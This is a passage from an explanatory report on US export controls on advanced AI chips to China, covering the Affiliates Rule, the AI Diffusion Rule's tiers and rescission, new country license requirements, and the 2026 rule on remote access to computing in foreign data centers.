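Critics thought BIS was closing a gap it had created. Two days earlier, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun to circulate in Washington. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the memo alleged that BIS's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced chips. Tech Times also cited a Bloomberg report that administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had created a loophole.

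Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that chips might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries for almost a year, in unknown numbers. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeated an estimate of hundreds of thousands, which the South China Morning Post got from a single source. Tom's Hardware referred to chips in its headline but servers in its text, a large difference because one server can hold several chips.

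BIS maintained that the requirement had never lapsed, and there is evidence that others read the law this way before the guidance. Lawyers wrote in the National Law Review in 2025 that chip controls older than the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect. In its January 2026 rule on license reviews (Federal Register, 2026), BIS set a presumption of denial for companies with a headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if they were located elsewhere. That policy would have had much less effect if those companies could buy the most powerful chips without a license.

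Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that trade lawyers also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. China's commerce ministry nevertheless accused the United States of abusing export controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes a position between the two in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), describing the guidance as closing an "ambiguity".

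BIS has the better legal argument. It never repealed the 2023 requirement, and a promise not to enforce a new worldwide rule is weak evidence that it had given up an older rule about Chinese companies. But the AI Diffusion Rule did make the requirement stricter. As Hogan Lovells points out, the 2023 version applied only if the exporter knew who the buyer's parent was, while the version BIS moved in January 2025 applies on a strict liability basis, so an exporter can violate it unknowingly. An exporter that mistook a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia for a local company would have complied with the 2023 version but violated the one BIS said it was enforcing.

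There may also have been a gap in practice, whatever the law required. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* attributes the guidance to questions from industry, so at least some companies were unsure what the rules required. BIS's relief for data centers suggests it expected some of them to hold chips sold without a license.

Companies that have already made sales have the most at stake in this dispute. If there was a loophole, their sales were legal and BIS could only stop new ones. If the requirement never lapsed, they may face penalties, although they could argue that BIS's announcement misled them.

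In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated the headquarters test as existing law and called the new control on rented computing a "logical extension" of it. BIS also told data centers, foundries and chip exporters to look for any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This check is broader than finding the parent's headquarters and could reveal the 49 percent stake in the table.

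### The 50 percent test

BIS put the Affiliates Rule into effect on September 29, 2025. The rule automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they directly or indirectly owned a stake of 50 percent or more. Exporters had to add up the stakes of all listed owners.

In one of BIS's examples, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent. Together they own half of C, so C is restricted. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too, although A and B together have only a 25 percent economic interest in it. A listed company's direct stake of 49 percent is almost twice as large, but does not by itself make the partly owned company restricted. If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply.

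BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers financial sanctions. BIS reasoned that exporters already checked for ownership at that level to comply with those sanctions and would find the same figure easier than a lower one. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

Companies can get around an ownership threshold, like a performance limit, by staying just below it. A listed company that owns exactly half of a joint venture could sell 1 percent and escape the rule, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall under the performance limits. BIS tried to discourage this by calling a significant minority stake, or shared board members, a "red flag" that requires the exporter to look more closely. The agency could also list a minority-owned company by name. A restricted affiliate could ask for an exclusion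 if it posed little risk of diversion.

The Affiliates Rule also covered affiliates of companies on BIS's separate list of military end users and affiliates of certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions. BIS extended the foreign direct product rules for listed companies to their affiliates. The rule did not restrict American companies with listed owners.

BIS hoped that the Affiliates Rule would reduce its "piecemeal regulatory activity" by replacing many follow-on rules for new affiliates with one general test. Exporters, however, would have to find the affiliates themselves.

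### A duty to find the owners

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls the resulting obligations "eye-popping". Before the rule, an exporter could search the government's combined screening list for the buyer's name. Under the rule, that list no longer identified every restricted company, so the exporter also had to investigate the buyer's owners and the owners of those owners.

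If the exporter knew of a listed owner but couldn't determine the size of the owner's stake, it had to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception. If it didn't know of a listed owner but there was one, it could still be liable, although BIS would consider its lack of knowledge when setting a penalty.

BIS acknowledged that ownership records are hard to obtain in some countries. It pointed exporters to private firms that sell ownership analysis for sanctions compliance. That helps an exporter with a large compliance department more than a small exporter that sells ordinary parts and has never paid for such a service.

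BIS expected the rule to lead to 245 extra license applications and 35 appeals a year. These figures are a poor measure of the total burden because they exclude the time companies spend investigating buyers that turn out to be unrestricted.

The government eased the rule's introduction with a 60-day general license that allowed many sales to affiliates in certain partner countries, and to joint ventures with companies from the United States or those countries. BIS suspended the whole rule before the 60 days were over.

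### Suspended for a truce

On October 9, 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced restrictions on exports of permanent magnets and rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and electronics. The timing does not prove that China was responding to the Affiliates Rule, but both governments soon suspended their measures. According to the law firm Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, China suspended the October restrictions after trade talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in South Korea.

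The United States then suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) calls this one of the administration's "key concessions". Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* adds that China agreed to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

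In its legal notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned neither China nor a trade agreement. It wrote that it would continue to evaluate US security and foreign policy interests related to the affiliates. BIS received 29 public comments on the Affiliates Rule but did not consider them in deciding on the suspension.

The notice was also hard to follow. BIS suspended "all changes" made by the rule, then listed instructions, numbered as high as 29, that would take effect when the suspension ended. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* notes that the original rule had only 17 instructions, and that the notice seemed to suspend some amendments and not others.

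Under the notice, the Affiliates Rule would have returned automatically on November 10, 2026. Shortly before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, again without giving a reason or considering the comments. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, makes the reason clearer. It reports that the two governments had agreed in September to extend their wider trade arrangement to the same date. China extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff on American goods, special port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and restrictions on 11 others.

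Not all of the suspensions end on the same date. In late November, People's Daily reported that China would continue to suspend its near-total ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27 (*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). If the United States lets the Affiliates Rule return on January 11, China will have about two weeks to decide whether to let its ban return too.

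A suspension like this depends on what the other government does, not on whether BIS still thinks the rule is needed. BIS had argued that listed companies were using affiliates to get around the controls. If that was true in September 2025, it was presumably still true in November. The administration accepted that risk in exchange for minerals that American manufacturers need, and kept the ability to restore the rule quickly if China broke the agreement.

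That choice weakens controls on AI chips less than controls on most other goods, because the headquarters test still applies to the chips. A listed Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia cannot buy H100s without a license, whether or not BIS enforces the Affiliates Rule. But an exporter can now sell the subsidiary goods outside the chip entries, such as RTX 4090D gaming cards, if no other restriction applies.

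### Compliance during a suspension

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the "legally distinct" standard applies again during the suspension, but advises companies to keep assessing their dealings with foreign affiliates. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the time to reduce exposure to companies that the rule would restrict and to fill gaps in ownership records. A cautious exporter therefore does much of the research that the rule would require, even while it is suspended.

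A compliance department needs to know whether it can ship to each foreign buyer today and whether it still could if the Affiliates Rule returned. It also needs to check separately any sales from the 42 days when the rule was in force, because BIS did not forgive earlier violations when it suspended the rule.

Suppose an American distributor agrees in December 2026 to deliver 500 RTX 4090D cards to a Malaysian company in February. The buyer is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company whose Entity List entry requires a license for all goods under US jurisdiction. The cards fall outside entry 3A090, so the headquarters test does not apply, and the distributor needs no license in December. It will need one for the February delivery if the suspension has ended by then.

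The distributor probably cannot get that license in advance, because BIS can return an application for an export that does not yet need a license. If the distributor applies on January 11, BIS may take until April to decide. The distributor could add a contract clause that lets it cancel the sale, or ship all 500 cards before January 10.

Early shipment would be legal, but it is the kind of stockpiling that BIS tries to prevent by giving little notice of other rules. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule until a published date, which has given listed companies more than a year to buy through their affiliates or reduce their stakes to 49 percent.

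## Country tiers, allies and diversion risk

Tests based on ownership or headquarters work only if the exporter knows who will end up with the chips. A trading company in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian owners passes both tests but can still resell its servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. BIS has therefore also controlled chip exports by destination, including exports to countries friendly to the United States.

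### Why the controls spread beyond China

Suppose a server costs $300,000 in Malaysia and a buyer in China will pay $400,000 for it. A reseller makes a profit if moving the server costs less than $100,000, including the risk of punishment. If BIS requires a license for exports to Malaysia, the reseller can order through Thailand instead, perhaps at a higher cost. The trade stops only when every remaining route costs more than the difference in price.

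The October 2022 chip controls left almost all of these routes open. A year later, BIS extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and to the rest of D:5. Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts* (2023) describes the extension as a measure against circumvention.

BIS took these groups from its existing regulations, which sort countries by national security and missile technology concerns. A country that raises no such concerns can still be a convenient place to resell chips. Malaysia and Singapore were in none of the three groups, so the extension did not cover them.

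### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have covered every route at once through a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, those classified under 3A090.a, though BIS eased the requirement for some countries.

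| Tier | Places | Access to the most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others | Almost unrestricted for companies based in these places |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Singapore and Brazil | Limited quantities, with more for approved data center operators |
| Restricted | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | The existing restrictions |

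Six of the 18 partners were outside Europe: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The other twelve were Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Norway and the United Kingdom. About 120 countries faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them gets the model without training it. A new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS excluded models whose developers publish the weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the most powerful model with published weights.

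### How much a middle-tier country could buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allocated each middle-tier country 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. It would generally have approved license applications until a country reached that figure and refused them afterwards. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the count began on January 1, 2025, and that approved data center operators had separate allocations.

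If a Malaysian cloud company without approved status had received a license for 30,000 H100s, the order would have used 475 million TPP and left 315 million for other license applicants in Malaysia. If a second company had then asked for 25,000 H100s, the remaining allowance would have covered fewer than 20,000.

The first company could have freed itself from the country limit by becoming a "national" validated end-user. Its later purchases would have counted against its own allocation, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts at the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. BIS set these company limits one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models with military uses.

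Chips installed by American operators with "universal" status would not have counted against Malaysia's allocation either. Even under the 7 percent cap, a very large operator could have put more chips there than all the ordinary license applicants combined.

BIS measured allocations in computing power rather than number of chips, so each allocation would have covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. 790 million TPP equals only about 14,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

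### Security conditions

Operators seeking approved status had to protect the chips and the data on them to FedRAMP High, a standard the US government uses for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. BIS also set conditions on ownership, staff, supply chains and defenses against cyberattacks aimed at AI systems. Operators had a year to meet some of these conditions, rather than the 120 days they had to comply with most of the rule.

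One company may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may provide the guards. BIS wanted the owner of the computing equipment to apply. If that owner could not vouch for something, it had to identify the company responsible, and BIS could require the owner to get written assurances from that company.

The White House also offered to double a country's allocation, to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, if its government signed an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

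### Objections to the tiers

According to Morrison Foerster, chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared it would limit access to chips they needed. The executives had sales to lose, but the European complaint also reflected a flaw in the rule, which counted only ten of the EU's 27 members as partners. A company in Germany could have bought chips almost freely but might have needed American permission to move them to Poland, even though goods normally move freely within the EU.

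The country limit also did not vary with population. India and Malta had the same allocation, though India has well over a thousand times as many people. Any large Indian company would have had to seek approved status or compete with every other applicant in the country for 50,000 chips.

BIS said its three-year plan would make the rules more predictable. But it declined to set allocations beyond 2027, because it could not foresee the security situation or the state of the industry. A company investing in a data center in 2025 would expect to replace its chips several times, so it needed to know what it could buy after 2027.

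### Eighteen months without enforcement

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Trump administration's BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind and replace it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The announcement also left exporters unsure which license requirement applied to each destination, as it had with Chinese-owned buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the narrower requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries with a worldwide one, so an exporter with a customer in Vietnam had to decide whether BIS was still enforcing the older requirement.

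BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026. It replaced the worldwide license requirement with the earlier one for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, and deleted the entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the exception for manufacturing (ACM) and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

The worldwide reach of the US rule on foreign-made chips matters for the new controls. Before January 2025, the rule generally covered a foreign-made chip only if it was going to a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Malaysia is in none of those groups, so a Taiwanese factory might have been able to ship chips to a Malaysian-owned data center without coming under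 US law, unless the chips were subject to it for another reason. BIS could have added Malaysia to the old list of destinations, but it would have had to amend the list again for each new country.

### Agreements with Gulf states

After abandoning the tiers, the administration negotiated with some governments one at a time. On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS's announcement, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both in group D:4, so sales of advanced chips to them had required licenses since 2023.

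In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, each company's limit is close to 2 billion TPP. That is about two and a half times the ordinary country allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule, but less than half of what the rule would have let an approved national company buy by the end of 2027.

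Negotiating with each country lets US officials match the conditions to that country's risks and ask for something in return, such as investment in the United States. But a poorer country may get fewer chips than a richer one that poses the same risk, because it has less to offer. Under a published allocation, every government gets the same terms and knows what to expect.

### Five more countries

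BIS rescinded a worldwide license requirement partly because it offended other governments, and imposed a smaller one in the same document. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries.

A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), linked the rule's timing to politics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under growing pressure to strengthen the controls after reports that his department had ignored smuggling. BIS released the rule as President Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi Jinping in China. A few days earlier, the press had reported allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had passed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies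 the allegations. The case may help explain why BIS chose Southeast Asian countries, but not why it chose Brazil.

Under the new country requirement, an American-owned data center in Malaysia can receive chips without a license if the sender files reports with the Bureau of Industry and Security. A Japanese-owned data center there needs a license even if the sender files those reports, although Japan was one of the 18 partners under the AI Diffusion Rule and chips sent to Japan itself face no destination-based license requirement.

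The exclusion makes some sense as a security measure, because American authorities can punish an American parent more easily than a foreign one, and the reports show BIS where the chips went. But the Japanese operator may have equally good security, and it has to wait for a license while its American competitor does not. BIS could have asked trusted foreign companies for the same reports, or let them qualify after a review.

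The Secretary of Commerce can add to the five countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that if governments "tolerate evasion" of the rule, it would consider restricting imports from their countries, requiring new licenses for chips, or giving the countries a lower status in the export control system. It may also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

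### How the five countries responded

Singapore's digital development and trade ministries said they were talking to affected companies and American officials. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), the talks covered ways to give Singapore companies "trusted access" to chips. The ministries said Singapore did not condone companies that used their ties to the country to break other countries' export controls.

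A Thai vice minister for commerce said that Thailand had prepared for the rule, did not want to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also reports that Indonesia was reviewing the measure and asking companies how it might affect investment. None of these three governments threatened to retaliate.

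Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit from its trade ministry to export AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. The press had reported earlier that month that Washington was drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, so the threat of a US rule may have encouraged Malaysia to act. On November 13, 2026, three days before BIS released the new rule, the ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether they had left legally.

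These measures help BIS because Malaysian customs officers can inspect shipments in Malaysia, which American officials usually can't do. They also make the new license requirement harder to justify to Malaysia, which had already adopted its own control. BIS has not announced what a country must do to get off the list. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026), experts warned that the restrictions could damage the region's reputation and its plans for AI.

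### What allies can control themselves

The United States also depends on allies to set their own export rules, especially for the machines Chinese factories need to make chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, surveys the export laws of the main chip-producing allies.

Most allies base their controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The arrangement also forbids controls directed at a particular state, so it cannot produce a rule aimed at China.

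In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands used national powers instead. Japan required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 trade law. The Dutch government used an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods on public security grounds. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal authority only partly explains why allies have done less than the United States, and that political will and the capacity to enforce controls also matter.

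Allied laws have gaps. In March 2025, Allen and Goldston found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that none had publicly restricted named Chinese chip and AI companies the way the United States had. Taiwan moved closer to the American approach in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its own list of restricted companies. Unlike the American rules, the Dutch and Japanese controls also did not stop their citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories in other ways. According to Reuters, Japan did not apply a presumption of denial, so a Japanese company had a better chance of getting a license.

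Companies can legally avoid export controls that don't cover activity abroad. In 2019, for example, Japan began requiring individual licenses to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japan's rules did not cover. This defeated the purpose of the rules without breaking them, much as a Chinese buyer does by using a data center abroad.

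US allies Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans for controls in March 2023, but the Japanese controls didn't begin until July and the Dutch ones until September. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by Allen and Goldston, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Some of the increase may have been for new factories that China would have equipped anyway, but the timing supports BIS's claim that buyers stockpile when they know a rule is coming.

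### The exception for countries with equivalent rules

In December 2024, BIS encouraged allies to adopt rules matching its own by extending US controls to foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. Allen and Goldston point out that BIS counted as American-origin any chip made with American machines, which includes practically every chip in the world. A machine built in South Korea could therefore need a US license to be exported to China.

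BIS exempted countries with export controls similar to its own. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the exemptions as a reward for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea did not get one, so the American rules covered its equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when companies shipped them from South Korea. South Korea could gain an exemption later by adopting equivalent controls.

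This gives an allied government a choice between licensing its own companies' exports and leaving the decisions to Washington. Many governments would rather decide themselves, so they can weigh the harm to their own industry. The risk for the United States is that a country adopts an equivalent list of goods but approves applications that BIS would have refused, so BIS would have to monitor how the ally applies its rules as well as what they contain.

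That takes experienced staff and regular contact. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has cut back its staff's dealings with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated earlier agreements. In Europe, BIS would have to deal with national governments as well as the EU, because each member state still enforces its own export controls.

### For and against rules based on countries

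A shipment's destination country is much harder to disguise than its buyer, because a smuggler can register a new firm in a week but the exporter still has to declare where the goods are going. Country rules are also easy to follow, and they let officials examine a sale before the chips leave. If BIS relied only on lists of companies, it would usually learn about a front company after the first shipments had gone. Country rules also give governments a reason to police their own ports, and Malaysia's permit requirement suggests that this can work.

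One objection to country-wide license requirements is that they delay honest buyers. If one order in fifty from a country is a cover for diversion, the other forty-nine must wait for a license too. Officials may still approve the diverted order if its paperwork looks convincing, or resellers may move to a country exempt from the requirement. BIS can add that country, but if it keeps adding countries, it will end up with something close to the worldwide requirement it has just rescinded.

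ECIPE's *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation* argues that unilateral controls may be effective at first but eventually push non-American firms, especially in the chip industry, to replace American components. Few companies can do that today for the most advanced AI chips, so the argument is stronger for chipmaking equipment, where Japanese and Dutch firms already compete with American ones. It will apply to AI chips too if Chinese or other manufacturers can offer Southeast Asian data centers comparable products in large quantities.

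A country rule works better the harder it makes diversion. If resellers can divert chips through another country almost as easily, BIS burdens a whole country and gains little. Malaysia and Singapore have large data center industries, so a big order there looks normal. A reseller forced to move to a country with few data centers will find it harder to explain an order for 10,000 chips, even if no license is required there. BIS has a better case for singling out countries like Malaysia and Singapore than for setting limits on 120 countries, but it has not published the diversion estimates that would show whether it chose the right five.

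## Renting computing power in another country

A Chinese company can remotely use AI chips in a Malaysian data center. An engineer in Hangzhou logs in, uploads data and a program, and downloads a trained model some weeks later. The chips stay in Malaysia, so a customs officer checking their location would find nothing wrong. Such remote use was generally legal until November 2026.

### Why renting was not an export

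Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad or hands over. A company that rents out computers over a network does neither with the computers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly did not count it as an export when a foreign customer ran software on American servers, as long as the customer could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

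Some limits still applied to rented computing. For example, an American who knowingly helped a foreign missile program could break the law without exporting anything.

Treating computing as a service made more sense in 2009, when a typical customer rented capacity to host a website or run a simulation. A customer who trains an AI model can download the model's weights as a file and keep running the model in its own country on weaker chips, even after the operator closes the account.

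Renting leaves the United States better placed than smuggling would. The operator knows how many chips each customer is using, can cut a customer off, and keeps the hardware out of Chinese hands. But these advantages matter little if the operator isn't required to find out who the customer is.

### Attempts to close the gap

BIS asked the public about cloud access when it revised the chip limits in October 2023. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity rather than export law, and it would not have required licenses. It would have covered American providers and the foreign firms that resell their services, but not a Singaporean company renting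 out its own servers. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the proposal.

Members of Congress have tried to amend the Export Control Reform Act through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control a foreign person's use of a listed item over a network, as it controls exports of the item. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by a large majority in January 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

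Meanwhile, BIS used its existing powers in narrower ways. When it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that an exporter might need a license to supply a cloud provider if it knew the provider would train models for a Chinese customer's weapons or military intelligence work. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) reports that in January 2026, BIS began requiring customer checks and safeguards against remote access for case-by-case review of chips such as Nvidia's H200 going to China. By the end of August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) had reported that Washington might restrict remote use more generally.

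### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

BIS released the November rule within days of Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Huang had acknowledged a personal relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

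Several outlets connect these events to the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), wrote that the rule followed greater scrutiny of chip exports after "an alleged espionage scandal" involving Nvidia.

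The scandal may explain the date of the rule's release, but it cannot explain where the idea came from, since officials had been considering such limits for months and the House had twice voted to authorize them. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that after BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

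### What section 744.24 requires

Under the new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, BIS still regulates the movement of chips but now also considers whom the data center will serve. BIS did not declare that renting a chip is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the older position without overturning it.

An exporter needs a license to ship covered items if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives certain customers access to a significant volume of computing power. The covered items are the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the matching "z" items, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

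In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately ignores the facts. A supplier that ships 5,000 chips to a new company with no visible customers can't protect itself by not asking who will use them. A supplier that asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies does have a defense, though not under the headquarters test as BIS now enforces it.

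The license requirement concerns access by companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The access may be "direct or indirect", and the data center may provide it "to or for" the company, so going through a middleman does not remove the requirement.

BIS set the limit for a significant volume at 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance). The number of chips this allows depends on the chip model.

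| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B300 | About 56,000 | About 214 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Any number, because 3A090 does not cover it |

A data center can hold up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, and three full racks would exceed it.

The limit of 757 H100s is low enough to obstruct training of the most advanced models, but a Chinese developer could still train a capable model abroad. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, to train its V3 model of December 2024. At that rate, 757 chips would need about five months, not counting failed runs and earlier experiments. The most advanced models take far more computing. A training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the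 weights of a closed model, would occupy the same chips for more than ten years at 40 percent of their peak speed.

TPP also measures speed rather than total work. If BIS counts the chips available to a customer at any one time, a company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds the limit although it uses only 24,000 chip-hours, while a company that rents 700 for a year stays below the limit and uses more than 6 million.

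It's also unclear whether each customer gets its own allowance. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building. None is near the limit, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator would add them up, since the word "aggregate" suggests a combined total.

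An operator also has to count its linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also lists the limit and the method of counting sites together as subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

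Other provisions prevent simple workarounds. Under BIS's ordinary "de minimis" rules, a foreign-made product can fall outside US control if American parts make up only a small share of its value. That exception does not apply here if the reexporter knows of the prohibited use, so building an American chip into a foreign server does not avoid the control. The control also applies when a data center operator changes how it uses chips it already has, even if it bought them secondhand and had no part in the original export.

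Officials will review applications to rent out chips case by case, which is more lenient than how they treat sales. A Chinese AI company that wants its Malaysian subsidiary to own 1,000 H100s faces a presumption of denial, but a data center that wants to rent the company the same chips does not.

The 90-day period for data centers that already provide such services ends on February 17, 2027. Any that continue without a license after that may "face future export restrictions", which would be a serious problem for an operator that needs new chips every few years.

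The control has a large gap for chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia therefore appears to be outside section 744.24. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license.

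### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose the products or videos each person sees. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exclusion, a Chinese retailer's data center might have needed a license to recommend products to customers in Thailand.

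The reasoning is sound for systems that recommend shoes but weaker for those that recommend social media posts. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers in the same rule, and a recommender system determines which posts reach millions of people. BIS seems to mean AI that writes disinformation, but distributing it may matter as much.

Recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, and some companies need both. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, recommends videos and also develops language models. Suppose such a company rents 3,000 H100s in Thailand and uses 2,500 for recommendations and 500 for a language model. If exempt work does not count toward the limit, the remaining 500 chips come to 7.9 million TPP and the data center needs no license. At night, when fewer people are watching videos, scheduling software can move 1,000 chips from recommendations to the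 language model in minutes. The nonexempt work then takes 23.7 million TPP, almost twice the limit.

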